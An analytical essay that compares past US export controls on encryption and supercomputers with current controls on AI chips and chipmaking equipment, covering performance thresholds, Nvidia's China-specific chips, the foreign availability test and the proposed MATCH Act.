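Cipher machines would have passed all four tests, but software still replaced them. A program can also imitate an AI chip exactly, but it has to run on another chip and will usually be far slower than the original. DES could move from hardware to software because people already owned more than enough computing power to run it. For AI, computing power itself is scarce, and no program can create more of it.

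Detectability is probably the weakest of the four. Sastry and colleagues admit that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. A satellite photograph of a data centre also doesn't show who is using it or for what, so officials would need reports from the operator or an inspection to find out.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

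TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan, so American control over them depends on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, BIS requires a licence if both of these conditions hold:

- The maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment came from such technology or software.
- The product, and its buyer or destination, fall within a category that the regulations name.

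Advanced chips nearly always meet the condition about how they were made, because their designers use American EDA software and the foundries use American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. So when BIS names a type of chip and a destination, TSMC needs a licence to ship that chip there, even if the chip never enters the United States and the customer is based elsewhere. TSMC could in theory replace every American tool, but no other country supplies a full set.

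The rule can also apply to toolmakers. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of a Japanese company that used American machines, software or chips to build a tool. If the tool is of a controlled type, the company would need an American licence to ship it to China.

However, Washington has used this power sparingly against close allies, preferring to persuade them to pass their own rules. The Netherlands bans ASML from exporting EUV machines to China and requires licences for its more advanced DUV machines. Japan has required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Some in Congress want to go further. Baumgartner's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* proposes the MATCH Act, which would give allied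 governments 240 days to match American controls on the most important tools. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own controls to their companies' exports, for instance by restricting how those companies use American components.

Some parts inside the tools are also chokepoints. The bill directs officials to consider controls on parts such as deep ultraviolet light sources, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place. A Chinese toolmaker that can assemble a complete machine may still need to buy these parts abroad.

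### Why tools matter more than chips

*MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that controlling chipmaking tools gives more lasting leverage than controlling chips. A chip adds only its own computing power to a country's stock, and only for the few years before it wears out or becomes obsolete. Even a successful smuggler therefore has to keep smuggling, whereas a country with its own tools can keep making replacements.

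ASML's current standard EUV machine can expose 220 wafers an hour. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that an AI processor needs 20 EUV exposures and that a wafer holds 60 processors. One machine running without a break could then handle 264 wafers a day, or nearly 16,000 processors. Even if stoppages and defects halved that, it could do its part of the work for 10,000 processors in under two days. A factory needs all its other tools as well, so withholding any one that has no substitute may be enough to stop production.

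Chipmaking tools are also easier to track than chips. ASML sells a few dozen EUV machines a year to a handful of customers. Each machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's spare parts and engineers, so it is much harder than a chip to buy through a shell company and smuggle across a border.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA that immediately stopped them from selling chipmaking equipment to several plants run by Hua Hong, a large Chinese foundry company, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). An official can send such a letter within days, without first writing a new regulation.

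This leverage depends on buyers having no other supplier. Reinsch and Whitney argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that when the United States acts alone, Chinese factories buy from toolmakers in other countries or in China, and American companies lose the business. Applied Materials, which stands to gain from looser rules, helped fund their report. Their objection still holds for tools that several countries can make, but it is much weaker for EUV machines, because only ASML makes them and the Dutch government has already banned their sale to China.

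CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that the complexity of each technology and its market predicts China's progress towards self-sufficiency better than the strictness of the controls on it. In a 2024 analysis cited there, Bernstein Research expected China to meet its targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps to miss those for equipment and materials. Critics can fairly take this as a sign that controls do less than their supporters believe. It also supports controlling the stages that are hardest to reproduce, because a ban on anything else gives a rival a reason to develop something it can learn to make fairly soon.

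### What a copy costs

The contrast with encryption is clearest in money and time. A copy of PGP cost almost nothing and took seconds to make.

Buying AI chips costs far more, although a large company or a government can afford it. Nvidia publishes no price list, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell-generation chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At the upper figure, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million. Servers holding 10,000 of the older H100 chips would draw almost 13 megawatts before cooling, and newer chips need more.

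A foundry is a much bigger undertaking. In April 2024 TSMC expected to spend more than $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. The first took more than four years to go from its announcement in May 2020 to mass production in late 2024, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy any machine it wanted. For a factory with 20 EUV machines, those machines alone would cost $5 billion and equal more than 40% of the number ASML sold in 2025.

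| | Copying an encryption program | Buying 10,000 AI chips | Building a leading-edge foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | About $400 million | About $22 billion |
| Time | Seconds | Months | Four years or more |
| What else it needs | Any computer | A data centre with at least 13 megawatts | Tools from several countries and experienced engineers |
| What the owner gets | As many copies as they like | One cluster, useful for a few years | A continuing supply of chips |

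A country that cannot buy from ASML must first develop its own lithography machines, a cost that the table leaves out. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 alone, and it has more than 44,000 employees and about 5,100 suppliers. A latecomer would have to find or create its own versions of many of those suppliers, including Zeiss, although it would know from the start that EUV lithography works and could avoid some of ASML's mistakes.

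### What the controls cannot hold back

Much of what goes into a chip is still information. Chip layouts, machine drawings and factory recipes are files, and a thief can copy them as easily as PGP. ASML says that outsiders and its own employees have stolen its intellectual property and may do so again. Stolen drawings can save a rival years of trial and error, even if they do not include the skill to machine a mirror or raise a factory's yield. AI models are files too. Chip controls can make a model harder to train, but they cannot stop anyone from copying its weights once a developer has published them.

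Engineers can also take their skills to a competitor. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, later worked for Samsung and became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In the 1970s, the US government found that it could not use licensing to control what cryptographers knew. It has more power over chip engineers, and since October 2022 it has restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, even when the equipment is not American. But it does not have this power over Taiwanese or Korean engineers who accept better offers.

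Export controls also come too late for the tools that China has already bought. About 95% of the lithography systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. China has several hundred DUV machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, think its factories are beginning to make near-frontier chips with them. Washington can't take these machines back, but it can make them less useful by restricting parts, upgrades and repairs. The MATCH Act would require a licence for any servicing at the most important Chinese factories.

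Many chipmaking tools still go to China legally. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned about $18.7 billion there in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. China also accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2025. Many of these tools are for older kinds of chips, but a deposition machine or a DUV scanner may also be useful for advanced ones.

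The concentration that gives Washington its leverage also makes it dependent on Taiwan. An earthquake, a blockade or a war there could stop the supply of advanced chips to American companies, and there is little spare capacity because TSMC's most advanced lines are already fully booked. Factories in Arizona, and Intel's and Samsung's new processes, reduce the danger only slowly. Chip controls may make it worse in one respect, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if TSMC's factories shut down.

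## Performance limits that technology overtakes

Officials cannot judge every program or computer separately, so both policies set a numerical limit above which exporters need a licence. For encryption the limit was on key length, and for AI chips it is mainly on processing speed. The limit stays where officials set it while technology keeps improving. This happened with supercomputers in the 1990s as well as with encryption, even though supercomputers are physical hardware.

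### Key length and faster searches

Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month by trying keys. Trying all 1.1 trillion in that time would have required testing roughly 400,000 a second. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or nearly 5,500 years.

Each doubling of computer speed offsets one bit of key length. If speed doubles every 18 months, 24 years of progress offsets 16 bits, and a 56-bit key is then as weak as a 40-bit key was at the start. Someone with more money can buy more machines instead of waiting, because a key search divides almost perfectly among them. A thousand machines can each try a thousandth of the keys and finish about a thousand times sooner.

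The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products could get quick approval if they used one of two RSA ciphers, both trade secrets, with keys of no more than 40 bits. A month's protection was too short for a company's product plans, let alone its personnel records.

By 1997 the argument had moved to 56-bit keys. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, told a House committee that volunteers on the internet had needed 78,000 computers and 96 days to break one 56-bit message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, thought such figures misleading because they assumed general-purpose computers. DES, the usual 56-bit cipher, runs far faster on a chip designed for it. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research had published a design for a million-dollar machine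 that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average, but DES remained in use.

The foundation therefore built a machine for about $200,000. An ordinary personal computer controlled 1,536 custom chips, which decrypted a sample of the message with one key after another and flagged any result that might be readable. The machine found a key in less than a week on average, so it tested at least 60 billion keys a second. At that rate, it could have tried every 40-bit key for a similar cipher in under 20 seconds. In July 1998 it won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. When the government dropped its key recovery condition for 56-bit exports later that year, a campaign group could already break 56-bit encryption.

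A fixed limit on key length therefore became stricter every year, as the products that Americans could freely export protected their buyers less and less. These weak exports were acceptable to the NSA but not to the companies trying to sell them. In 1996 a group of cryptographers recommended at least 75 bits for new systems, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

### When supercomputers were easy to control

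*Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned, found that controls on powerful computers had worked very well during the Cold War. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. These machines cost tens of millions of dollars each, and their makers sold them directly and helped install them. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan controlled about ten of the fastest computers by name.

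By the mid-1980s manufacturers around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department removed export controls on the first group of them because it could not realistically track them. Supercomputers were still rare, so the controls on them stayed in place.

In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced the list of names with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS estimates a computer's peak speed from its design, adjusting for the length of the numbers it works with, rather than measuring how fast it completes a real task.

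The limit then rose repeatedly. The table is based on the history in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) of the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Licence limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
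| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Some of these dates are when presidents announced the changes, which took effect later. From 1996 until August 2000, military buyers faced a lower limit than civilian buyers. In the six years to January 2002, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 rule's threshold for a "supercomputer".

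Officials mostly set the new limits according to what the industry was about to sell. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), complained that this put availability ahead of security. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, GAO (2000) counted 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, only 22 of which the president's report to Congress had discussed. GAO (2002) again asked for a more thorough analysis when the limit rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

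### What made a physical machine uncontrollable

Goodman and colleagues tried to work out when a computer becomes too hard to track. They looked at its size, age and price, how many units were in use, whether the maker sold it directly, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Manufacturers' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

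Upgrades made a limit on each machine's performance particularly easy to avoid. In the early 1990s workstation makers began selling computers in which several processors shared one memory. A customer could buy a small version below the limit, switch it off, insert more processor boards and restart it as a much faster machine. The maker might never find out. Buyers abroad could therefore avoid the export licence that the faster machine would have needed by importing the smaller computer and the extra boards separately.

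The study concluded that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995. It projected that this threshold would rise to about 7,500 by 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The Clinton administration relied heavily on the study when it raised the limits in 1996, and licences for computer exports fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

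*Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence that these machines were uncontrollable. The study had said that tracking them would cost too much, but had not estimated the cost. This criticism is fair, and the government may have given up some control earlier than it needed to. But the study's forecast was, if anything, too cautious, because it gave little weight to clusters of linked computers.

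### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a group of separate computers that share a task over a network. Building one requires only ordinary machines, network equipment and software to divide the work, and some of that software was free on the internet by 1995. The export rules covered each machine separately, so a buyer could legally import all the parts of a cluster far above the performance limit.

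GAO reported in 2000 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the export limit was 28,000. It called the export controls ineffective. The fastest mass-market processor that August was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected a four-processor computer by the autumn with a rating of about 24,000, so three of them together would, in theory, exceed 70,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, and an Indian research centre already had one.

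Adding up the MTOPS of a cluster's computers overstates the cluster's performance, though. The measure depended heavily on processor clock speed and did not account for how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it to another machine. Goodman and colleagues found that the networks in clusters were typically 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well when each computer could work alone for a long time, as in some image analysis. They did badly at weather prediction, where the machines must keep exchanging results. The Los Alamos officials added that a cluster was harder to run than to build.

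These weaknesses kept the controls from becoming pointless. In a follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged hardware controls still viable but much weaker than before. They had trouble finding extremely important military uses that a hostile country would probably pursue and that a lack of controllable computers would seriously delay.

President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful measure existed, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records that by mid-2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", which counts trillions of calculations on long numbers. Under the new unit, people could still cluster machines that fell below the limit.

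### How the rules measure an AI chip

The measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP). The rule defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count both operations already, so one can just multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits in each operation.

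Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 156 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives a score of 4,992 in both cases, so a chipmaker can't get a lower score by advertising the chip's speed on longer numbers.

Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official, credited the department's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee with helping to define TPP precisely, according to WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*. The same committee had reported on the 70,000-MTOPS clusters in 1999. TPP has some of the same weaknesses as MTOPS, because it is also a theoretical peak and ignores memory and the connections between chips.

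### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached 4,800 on what was in effect the TPP scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model involves constant communication between thousands of chips, so officials were targeting what had been the bottleneck in clusters.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one specification. It cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing speed alone and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the newer and much faster H100. Chinese customers could legally buy chips with the full processing speed that the rule was supposed to deny them.

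In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that measure, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET). Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS explained the change by saying chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military uses. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, in effect to prevent a repeat of the clusters. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the new limit was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

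Mondaq, a legal news site, and the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, give the new limits for data-centre chips. A chip falls under the rule if it fits any row:

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
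| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. The chip covers about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just under 3.2. As a result, no row of the table applied to it.

This time Nvidia had to give up much of the chip's processing speed. The H100's TPP is nearly 16,000, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. But the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, against 80 in the usual H100, and memory often matters more than processing speed for inference, when a finished model answers questions. Officials had set the limit with training in mind, and the H20 was slow at training but good at inference.

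### "Whack-a-Chip"

*Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper by Gupta, Walker and Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded from this cycle that hardware limits were futile. It argued that chipmakers would always be tempted to sell chips just below the latest limit, and that Chinese developers would make good use of them. Its example was the RTX 4090, a gaming chip with a TPP of about 5,285 (330.3 × 16). The 2023 rule exempted gaming chips only below 4,800, so Nvidia needed to cut the chip's speed by just over 9%, and it released the RTX 4090D for China.

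Their main evidence was Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20s, spreading the work over many chips and using several methods that reduce the computing needed. The model outperformed other open-weight models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests.

The evidence was weaker than the word "futile" suggests. Gupta and colleagues could tell from the published code that Tencent had used recent Nvidia data-centre chips, but not which ones, so they relied on Tencent's own statement that these were H20s. They did not report how many chips Tencent had used or for how long. They also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, whereas by TPP it is about 15%. If Tencent did use H20s, it showed that a company could train a good model on permitted chips,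 but not that it could do so as cheaply or as quickly as with the best ones. A control intended to cause delay can work by raising costs.

Officials can, however, rewrite a limit that technology has overtaken. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying them to the current level of technology. BIS took a year to deal with the A800 and H800, and in 2025 it required licences for the H20, although it soon approved sales. In the 1990s officials could only raise the limit, because ordinary computers were about to pass it, but in 2023 they brought more chips under control. Extending controls in this way makes sense only if buyers cannot easily get equivalent chips elsewhere.

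However, a new rule does not remove chips that are already in China, and Chinese companies could buy A800s and H800s for about a year. Buyers also stockpile when they expect a new rule. Gupta and colleagues wanted officials to train models on restricted hardware themselves, to see how far Chinese developers could get with it. This would at least help officials base a limit on what people can do with a chip, as GAO had wanted for supercomputers.

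### Why scarcity matters more than being physical

Supercomputers are physical, so they cannot be copied as software can, but this no longer kept them out of reach once their parts were mass-produced. Those parts were scarce in 1985. By 2000, companies were making millions of processors for offices and homes, too many for anyone to keep out of laboratories in China or India, and enough of these processors together could do much of a supercomputer's work.

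AI chips look hard to control by the Stanford tests. They are small, companies sell them in large numbers, often through server makers, and buyers can add more later. Eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $240,000 to $320,000 at the prices its chief executive gave in 2024. Goodman and colleagues thought the market for a machine became much larger once it cost less than about $500,000. On these measures, an AI server is more like the workstations they considered uncontrollable than like a 1980s supercomputer.

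But those tests were about keeping track of individual machines. A developer who wants to train a leading AI model needs thousands of chips and cannot practically replace them with office computers. Even the chips that Nvidia weakened for China depended on the same few suppliers as its best ones. As long as that is true, officials can restrict the parts of a cluster as well as the finished cluster, which they could not do in 2000.

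Gaming chips are the most likely exception. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia sold to consumers, has a higher TPP than the A100. But it has much less memory, and Nvidia's driver software stopped 4090s from passing data directly to one another. In June 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp. published a modified driver that removed this block, and because the driver was only software, it spread as easily as PGP had. If gaming chips keep getting faster, ordinary ones will also pass a TPP of 4,800. Officials would then have to choose between requiring licences for consumer goods and raising the limit, as they did with computers in the 1990s.

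## Foreign availability as a test, from encryption to chipmaking tools

Each time officials raised the computer limits in the 1990s, they judged, without much analysis, that foreign buyers could soon get comparable computers anyway. US law has a formal procedure for making that judgement. Exporters seldom use it, and the government exempted encryption from it, but its four conditions help show where controls on chipmaking tools are strong and where they are weak.

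### The four conditions

The procedure is set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is part of the export regulations. The Secretary of Commerce can find that an item has foreign availability only if it meets all four conditions:

- Available in fact: The target country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- Non-US source: The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
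- Sufficient quantity: There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective. For China and other "controlled countries", this means enough to meet the country's military needs.
- Comparable quality: The foreign item has the characteristics that put the American one on the control list. It is also similar in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life.

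Evidence of availability can be as simple as a sales receipt, a catalogue or a stand at a trade fair. It can also be a copy of the supplier country's export laws, showing that they do not restrict the item. So availability can depend on a foreign government's rules as well as on foreign factories.

The regulations' definition of sufficient quantity suits a policy aimed at armies better than one aimed at a whole industry. A country might make enough chipmaking tools to supply its missile programmes but far too few to make AI chips for its internet companies. Under the regulations, that supply could count as sufficient, even though the present controls deliberately cover civilian customers too.

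### Requests, findings and overrides

Anyone can ask BIS at any time to assess whether an item is available abroad, by submitting evidence. A company that has been refused a licence has 90 days to request an assessment limited to that sale. Technical committees that advise the government can also certify that an item is available abroad, and the Secretary can start an assessment without a request. The Secretary has four months to decide on a company's request.

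After a positive finding, the Secretary must remove the national security control or approve the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can override the finding for six months. While the override is in force, the government must negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the supply. The president can extend the override by up to 12 months if he certifies that the talks are progressing. If the talks fail, BIS has to drop the licence requirement.

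The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of the 1979 law behind this procedure, but it still requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items are plentiful enough to make a control ineffective. The regulations have hardly been updated. In June 2026 they still cited the 1979 law, referred proposals to "the former COCOM regime" and listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, as controlled countries.

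The procedure is little used. In its paperwork notice *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected two respondents, who would each spend about 255 hours on a request. The procedure also applies only to items controlled for national security. BIS lists the AI chips it has restricted since 2022 under "regional stability", so a chipmaker may not be able to use the procedure.

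### How encryption was exempted

While encryption was on the Munitions List, officials could ignore comparable foreign products. Its move to the Commerce Department in late 1996 would normally have brought it under the foreign availability test, but Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), prevented this. In the order, President Clinton determined that exporting these products could harm national security and foreign policy even if comparable ones were available abroad. He added that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information.

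The order therefore set aside the 1979 law's provisions on foreign availability. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to act on what he found. The exemption remains in the regulations today.

The argument about secrecy had some merit. The quality of an encryption product depends on how hard it is to break, and the NSA probably knew more about that than anyone. If the Commerce Department had ruled that a foreign product was not comparable, the product's users might have guessed that the NSA could read their messages. But the exemption also helped the government by keeping the industry's best argument out of court.

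### Counting foreign encryption products

The industry took its evidence to Congress instead. In 1993 Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began surveying encryption products worldwide, and its president presented early results to two congressional subcommittees. By December 1997 the survey had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the foreign count to 805 products from 35 countries, led by the United Kingdom with 139 and Germany with 104. Most of the new products were software.

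The researchers searched for the products by posting a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and by going through trade magazines and buyers' guides. Most of the new information came from search engines and companies' web pages. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used one of five algorithms that the researchers classed as strong because they allowed keys longer than the 56 bits of DES.

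The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average. Readers had some reason for caution, because Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the export limits, paid for part of the work. Two of the five researchers also worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. And no one could tell from a company's web page whether its programmers had used the advertised algorithm correctly.

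A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had raised this problem in 1996. According to its press release, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, American software still dominated world markets. Customers could not check how strong a product's encryption was, so they sometimes chose a foreign product over an American one that looked weaker. American companies could therefore lose sales to a foreign product labeled "DES" even if it was less secure than advertised.

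At least 54 of the foreign products in the survey used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, when the general limit for American exports was 56 bits. This is better evidence than the total number of products, which made headlines, because one good program is a sufficient quantity of software. Even if most of the 54 had flaws, a foreign buyer needed only one that did not. By 1999 encryption would almost certainly have met all four conditions, but no one was allowed to apply them.

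### The 2015 finding on Chinese etching tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the test to a chipmaking tool, the anisotropic plasma dry etcher. It uses an electrically charged gas to cut almost straight down into a wafer, so that narrow trenches keep steep sides. According to BIS's notice opening the case, the control covered tools that could etch features of 65 nanometres or less with little variation across the wafer. Such tools help make flash memory, microprocessors and chips for radar.

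In July 2014 the industry association SEMI told BIS that China already made comparable tools. According to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*, proving this would give American toolmakers more equal access to foreign markets. BIS consulted other departments and the industry, then sent officials to China, where they visited a company that made the tools and a foundry that was using one. In its February notice in the Federal Register (2015), BIS announced that the tools met all four conditions and that continuing the control would be ineffective.

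The control came from a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that succeeded CoCom, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the State Department to propose that the group remove it. Three months later, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the tools eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers.

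The finding shows that being physical does not protect a tool from foreign competition, but not that Chinese tools were as good as the best American ones. BIS had to compare them with the characteristics in its own rule, and the rule's 65-nanometre standard was outdated, which made it easier to find foreign tools of comparable quality. Intel was already selling chips from its "14-nanometre" generation by then.

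### Why allied suppliers are decisive

American companies compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, and there is no American supplier of advanced lithography machines to restrict. The Dutch company ASML's main rivals in DUV machines are Nikon and Canon, which are Japanese. Dutch and Japanese export controls therefore largely determine what China can buy.

| | Encryption software, 1999 | Etching tools, 2015 | DUV machines, 2026 | EUV machines, 2026 |
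|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | Yes | Yes, made in China | Partly. The more advanced ones need a Dutch licence. | No. The Dutch government bans their sale to China. |
| Non-US source | Yes, in 35 countries | Yes | Yes, in the Netherlands and Japan | Yes, but only ASML |
| Sufficient quantity | Yes. One copy is enough. | Yes, according to BIS | Several hundred already in China | No |
| Comparable quality | Yes for some, though hard to check | Yes, by the standard in the rule | Yes. These are the leading makers' own machines. | Yes, but China cannot buy them |

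Encryption products were available from so many countries that persuading one or two governments to restrict them would have achieved little. For EUV machines, a single Dutch export rule is enough to end foreign availability.

But the allied rules have gaps. Japan's 23 categories include lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, according to TrendForce. The Dutch rules cover only some of ASML's DUV machines. Both governments tightened their rules in 2023 and 2024 under American pressure, but neither went as far as Washington now wants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

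The analyst Chris McGuire, who supports tighter rules, says chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, Japan's second largest and America's third largest. His statement appears in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Goodlander's office.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American tool controls, in effect trying to remove foreign availability by law. A presidential override requires the government to negotiate with supplier countries and to drop the control if the talks fail. Under the MATCH Act, if the talks failed, the government would instead extend American controls to the allies' companies.

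The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the text as drafted for introduction, sets out these steps:

- Within 60 days, officials would list the tools and the Chinese plants that the controls should cover.
- Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. The amended House version gives them 240 days.
- If an ally did not, the US government would refuse licences for selling its companies' tools and parts to China.
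- It would also block servicing of equipment at the listed plants, including remote repairs and software updates.
- It could lift these controls for any ally that later adopted its own, and the whole law would expire after five years.

The bill reverses the foreign availability test. Officials would list a tool if they found that no "country of concern" was making it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. This is a stricter quality standard than BIS used in 2015, when it compared Chinese etching tools with the figures in its own rule. The bill also presumes that everything in the list entry that contained those etching tools is covered, unless officials decide otherwise. Officials would make the comparison as of the day the bill becomes law, so on a plain reading, a listed tool would not come off the list if a Chinese equivalent caught up two years later.

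To reach foreign companies, the bill would cover tools with any controlled American content, though export rules normally ignore small amounts. Tom's Hardware points out that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American intellectual property, so almost none would be exempt. The bill would also cover every plant owned by certain companies, including Huawei, Hua Hong and Chinese toolmakers. Lawmakers say this would stop companies from buying equipment for an older factory and moving it to a more advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

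Supporters also present the bill as fair to American industry. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, says in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American restrictions are stronger than the allies' and put American companies last. SEMI made much the same complaint about etching tools in 2014, but it wanted the United States to lift its control, while Ricketts wants the allies to tighten theirs.

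Members introduced the bill in both chambers in April 2026, and it has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the bill would make the controls almost immutable, because an administration could no longer change them at will. That seems too strong for a bill drafted to expire after five years, but the bill would limit the president's freedom to trade the controls away.

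The MATCH Act had not become law as of December 5, 2026. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the holiday recess. The article also reports that JPMorgan expects such controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, and that the White House has told Europeans the bill is Congress's own initiative. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting on November 30. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls together rather than impose them.

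### Do controls create their own competitors?

The foreign availability test measures what exists today, so officials cannot use it to learn whether a control is encouraging someone to build a substitute that will exist in five years. The Chinese etching company was already in business as a competitor when BIS visited it.

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues in *H200*, an essay named after the Nvidia chip, that American export controls have repeatedly strengthened foreign competitors. He says foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the encryption rules ended. When the United States blocked satellite exports to China, including European satellites with American components, the European Union responded by subsidising its own component makers, and American suppliers lost business. In both industries, foreign companies advertised their products as free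 of American export restrictions. He also cites Turkey, which built a successful drone industry after Washington refused to sell it drones. He expects chip controls to leave China with a stronger chip and AI industry.

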